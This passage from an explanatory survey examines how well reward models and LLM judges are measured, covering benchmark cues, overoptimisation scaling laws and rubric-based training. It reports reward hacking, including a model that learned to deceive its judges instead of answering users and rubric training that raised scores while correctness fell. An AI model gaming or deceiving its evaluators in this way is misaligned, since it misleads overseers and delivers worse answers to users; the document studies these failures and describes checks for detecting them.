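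A second experiment left the reward models unchanged but subtracted the average score of other responses to the same prompt from each response's score. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5, two recent LLM judges. These losses are substantial, since selecting by the original scores had improved on random selection by only about 0.4 to 0.5 points.

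So although differences between prompts misled developers in Landesberg's study, they are useful for selecting data. However, a filter that uses them favours prompts that are easy to answer well and may leave out the hard ones. Better ratings for the selected data also did not clearly produce a better language model. In a preliminary comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski detected no difference between models trained on data selected with and without the subtraction.

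### Uses that accuracy does predict

Pairwise accuracy predicts usefulness most reliably for best-of-N sampling on tasks like those in the benchmark. It can also help developers reject clearly weak reward models before expensive training, but it is a poor basis for choosing among good ones.

Moderate accuracy can also be enough for comparing whole systems. On PPE's human votes, GPT-4o agreed with the voter on only 67.7% of pairs. But when the researchers used its verdicts to rank the 20 language models that had written the responses, the ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the voters' ranking, because many of its errors on single pairs cancelled out over thousands of comparisons. A consistent preference for one family of models would not cancel out, so this use still needs a check for such bias. A judge that ranks systems well is also not necessarily useful for training. Among the nine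 reward models used for training, this kind of rank correlation had almost no relation to the Arena results.

In all these uses, the relevant part of a score can differ sharply from the total. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally run Qwen 3.5 judge on 485 items from RewardBench 2. The judge met the paper's two overall requirements, calling identical answers a tie and picking the labelled answer often enough. But on the precise-instruction items, under a strict grading prompt, it picked the labelled answer in only 58 of 154 cases. Ties counted as failures, so it may have called a tie more often than it picked the wrong answer. Either way, the overall result would have badly misled a developer who needed the judge to check whether responses follow exact instructions.

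## How far the comparison between the two histories holds

The forecast that judge benchmarks will repeat the history of entailment benchmarks rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Entailment scores overstated what systems could do, because of features that researchers later identified in the tests, such as cues in the hypotheses.
2. Judge benchmarks share those features.
3. Nothing about judges or their benchmarks offsets them.

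If all three hold, judge scores probably overstate ability too. The precedent alone is weak support because it is little more than one case. MultiNLI reused SNLI's method, and GLUE then included MultiNLI. But the argument also includes causes, and researchers can look for each of them in a judge benchmark.

### Old failures cited against new models

Bowman (2021), who was also first author on the SNLI paper, makes the main objection to the first premise. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* argues that researchers kept repeating warnings drawn from old models after newer ones had improved. One example involves SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. In 2017, two researchers automatically added text to its passages that misled the best systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original items and 39 on one altered set. By 2019, XLNet scored 89 and 69, so the error rate on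 the altered items had halved. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

Delay explains part of this. Bowman randomly sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed pretrained language models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which was nearly three years old. Newer models could have given very different results. On a commonsense test in SuperGLUE, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

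Bowman also objected to how others cited ANLI. One later paper cited it as evidence that language models ignore negation, but low scores on ANLI are partly a result of how its makers chose the items. A test built the same way could even give a careful person a score of zero, because careful people sometimes disagree with the majority label.

HANS showed that BERT's 84% on MultiNLI still overstated how well it recognized entailment, and Bowman accepts that such findings exposed inflated claims. The mistake was to assume that BERT's successors had the same faults. The first premise therefore holds for the systems that earned the scores at the time, and any parallel claim about judges should also specify the period it covers.

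Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test's makers set out to trick that model or one like it. Much of the evidence about judges needs all three details. For example, the worse-than-chance result on RM-Bench's hard comparisons came from a 2024 reward model. The best scores have risen sharply since then, and the benchmark's makers designed those comparisons to mislead judges that favour a richer style.

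### Robustness as a by-product of accuracy

Fragility might even disappear on its own as models improve. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available models on 100 items from each of six datasets, including RewardBench. They tested each item in 24 versions, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, random noise in the prompt, and temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. They counted an item as robust only if the model gave the same answer to all 24.

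Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On a set of film reviews, every model was 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer to all versions of 81% to 94% of the items. If errors had fallen at random across the versions, a model with 97% accuracy would have been consistent on only 48% of the items (0.97²⁴). The researchers concluded that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, and that measuring it separately may deserve less effort.

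The experiment included only harmless changes to the prompt, so it supports this conclusion only for changes of that kind. A judge that always chose the longer answer could be perfectly consistent, because none of the changes affects which answer is longer. A model can also be consistent without being competent. In results the paper reuses from an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, the least accurate model on one dataset, at 4%, had the highest robustness score, 63%.

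A high score is also not always evidence of mastery, since RISE-Judge scored very differently on two sets of mathematics items. Even if robustness does follow mastery, the nine models were far from mastering judgment, scoring only 67% to 78% on RewardBench.

### Where judges acquire their habits

The second premise does not account for a difference in training. Developers trained most SNLI and MultiNLI systems on examples that came from the same workers and method as the test examples, so a cue learned in training was almost certain to appear in the test too.

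Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe what happens to a reward model when this match breaks down. They divide the features of a response into those that make it good and those that merely accompany good responses in the training data, such as length or an agreeable tone. If new data have the same mix of real quality but the accompanying features no longer go with the chosen responses, then

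P_new[r(chosen) > r(rejected)] ≪ P_training[r(chosen) > r(rejected)]

where r is the reward model's score and ≪ means "is much less than".

A benchmark score therefore overstates a judge's ability only if the benchmark contains the cues the judge has learned, and those cues favor the correct answer as they did in training. Suppose a reward model judges 60% of pairs correctly on their merits and picks the longer response in the other 40%. If the longer response is the right one in 90% of those, the reward model scores 60% + 0.9 × 40% = 96%. If length is uninformative, it scores 80%, and if the longer response is right only 10% of the time, it scores 64%. The last benchmark would make the reward model look worse than it is in ordinary use. Entailment tests drawn from the same source as their training data rarely understated a model's ability in this way.

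Trained reward models resemble the old entailment models more closely than prompted LLM judges do, because they learn directly from chosen and rejected responses. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 reward model on the HelpSteer3 preference data with the usual Bradley-Terry formula. The model scored 91.3% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and 41.3% on the hard ones. Different groups built HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench, so the preference for a rich style carried over from one group's data to another's.

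The researchers then altered the surface features of chosen responses during training and gave less weight to examples where this changed the reward model's scores most. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose to 50.0%, which is only chance level. When they instead measured this sensitivity once, before training, accuracy on these comparisons fell to 38.5%. An example that encourages a shortcut at one stage of training may be harmless at another, so a fixed list of "easy" examples, like the one Gururangan and colleagues made for SNLI, may be a poor guide to which examples to remove.

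A general-purpose model used as a judge may never have trained on pairs like the benchmark's. Its tendencies come from a much wider range of text and from post-training, so they are less likely to match the benchmark's cues. The second premise is therefore weaker for LLM judges, though not false. GPT-4o, for example, lost about 19 points when Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics items.

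Judges also have biases with no counterpart on SNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses. Fein and colleagues found that reward models raise or lower a response's score depending on how closely its style resembles that of particular language models. The kind of edit that had reduced length bias was not enough to correct this bias.

### Checkable answers, reasoning and rubrics

Three developments might offset the old problems: benchmarks with checkable answers, judges that reason before they decide, and *rubrics*, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading the response to a particular prompt.

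Checkable answers remove many disputed labels. But if a program can verify an answer during training, developers can use its verdict as the reward and may not need a judge. They need judges most for essays, advice and other open-ended work, where no such program exists. The most reliable labels in a judge benchmark may therefore come from tasks unlike those that most need a judge.

Reasoning and rubrics both improve judges' verdicts on fixed responses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 chose the same response as a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, 79.8% of the time without reasoning and 85.0% with it. After training on the larger model's verdicts, the rates were 90.0% without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Rubrics written by the larger model also helped a 14-billion-parameter judge match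 the larger model's scores.

These gains alone do not refute the third premise. A better judge also scores higher on the benchmark, so its score can still overstate its real ability by as much as before. Reasoning would reduce that inflation only if it made judges rely less on cues, and the evidence on self-preference was mixed.

### Optimising against a judge

Entailment systems mostly labelled sentences that already existed. Developers now train language models to write responses that a judge scores highly, so the judge's mistakes shape the responses it later scores. The closest case with entailment systems is the study of news summaries, in which ESIM chose among 100 candidates and the share of summaries with errors rose slightly instead of falling.

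Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens under such pressure. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses by proxy score, or trained a language model to raise that score, and checked the results with the gold model.

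They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the language model's original responses and the optimised ones. For best-of-N sampling, it depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly errors in the proxy undo it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at d = α/β.

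The table uses invented values to show the shape. α is 1 for both scores, and β is 0.25 for the gold score and 0.05 for the proxy score. Gao and colleagues did find a much lower β for proxy scores, although the formula fitted proxy scores less well.

| Responses per prompt (N) | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
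| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.14 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 2.66 | 0.66 |

The proxy score keeps rising as N increases, but the gold score peaks when N is about 148. By N = 60,000, the gold score has fallen almost to its level at N = 4. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have no reason to stop increasing N.

Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real and half is noise, so true quality still rises with the proxy score.

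Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a different problem, which occurs when selection reaches responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. HANS exposed the same kind of failure in BERT. McCoy and colleagues had to write misleading examples deliberately, whereas a language model trained against a judge can find them as training increases its reward. A benchmark of responses written before that training may contain no such examples.

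The researchers chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it also fitted the results of a later experiment that went up to 60,000. Larger proxy models reached higher gold scores. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out pairs were equally robust to optimisation, which favours ordinary benchmarks. But the gold model was a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their errors. The experiment also did not measure whether the gold model's preferences matched what people want.

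For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R(d) = d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also describes DPO and similar methods, so removing the separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization.

Fresh data should help. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the reward model with a newly trained one *k* times, at equal intervals, would raise the final gold score by βd log *k* if α and β stayed constant. Dynabench applied a similar idea to entailment.

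### How much more preference data helps

Larger datasets protect against over-optimisation, but with rapidly diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

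They also proved an upper limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support. In a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimisation can still help when K is smaller than the data term, but otherwise it cannot raise the limit and may exploit errors in the proxy.

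The best gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root from 2.53 to 3.55. Another increase of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, and by that curve the same increase would take 150 million. Both figures far exceed the size of the experiment's dataset. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a language model. They chose among and reweighted existing responses instead.

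### Agreement with a reference judge did not predict the result

Liu and colleagues tested reasoning and rubrics in judges used to train other models. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller Qwen 3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, and then used reinforcement learning to train three language models against each judge. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on fixed responses and how the gold judge scored the models trained against that judge. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

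| Judge used for training | Agreement on fixed responses | Gold scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained by rewards alone | 85.1 | Never became high |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Became high |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Became high |

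The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet the models trained against it ended up with poor gold scores. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement but had opposite results. Someone choosing among these judges by agreement would have picked one that led to poor gold scores over one that led to high gold scores.

Those high gold scores were misleading too. The researchers read 100 responses from a Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the model had learned to deceive the judge instead of answering the user. The same responses deceived the 120-billion-parameter gold judge, even when it was given more specific grading instructions. They also deceived GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark. In its creative-writing section, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

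Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might break down once models could manipulate a judge, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. In this experiment, the gold score kept rising after the responses had become worthless, so even a gold score cannot be relied on to fall when responses get worse if the gold judge is another language model.

### Rubrics that reward only what a response includes

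A rubric divides a vague judgment into smaller ones, which should be easier to get right. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two ways this can fail. The judge may apply the criteria wrongly, or the criteria may omit something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B checking its responses against the criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same responses.

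To detect wrong verdicts, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Typical errors included accepting half of a two-part requirement and crediting a claim that the response only implied.

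Applying the criteria correctly did not ensure that training improved the responses overall. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it compared the responses without the rubric. After training, completeness had risen by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

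The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Listing the facts that a good medical answer mentions is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. This explanation rests on correlations, and each configuration had only one training run. The panel's verdicts without a rubric may also have been biased.

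*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split in clinical consultations, at two model sizes and in every repeated run. Training against a rubric raised coverage of the required content by 5 points but lowered appropriateness, which the reward did not measure, by 28 points. A judge from the same family as the training judge detected less of the damage than judges from other families did. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports that some aspects of quality fall systematically while the total rubric score rises, so the total can hide the loss.

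*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a practical check in which, every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses to unfamiliar prompts. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning the training judge's preferences instead of improving.

### Work beyond the judge's own ability

That check needs a stronger judge, and for the hardest work there may not be one. SNLI labels could always be checked by asking more readers whether a hypothesis followed from a caption. But an AI judge of advanced mathematics or a long technical report may have to grade work it could not have produced. The JudgeBench results suggested that, outside coding, models judge answers about as well as they solve the problems themselves.

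The closest evidence of how such a judge would fail comes from the weak judges that Mahmoud and colleagues considered. Compared with the panel's majority verdicts on science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted a criterion in 19.8% of cases and wrongly rejected one in 4.4%. A small Qwen 3 judge was even more lenient on medical questions, with 37.1% wrong acceptances and 1.0% wrong rejections. GPT-5's medical figures were 4.4% and 3.0%. Errors in one direction are especially harmful in training, because a model can earn more reward by producing work that looks finished. This evidence is indirect because a judge weaker than the panel may still be able to do the task.

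A more capable judge would not necessarily be safe either. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a much weaker model deceived both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They gave the rubric to the model being trained, had it write ten responses per prompt, and measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell when the rubric was hidden. The drop shrinks as the model learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after that peak. The measure can suggest when to stop training, but it cannot identify which of two answers is correct, and it depends on the rubric describing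 good work.
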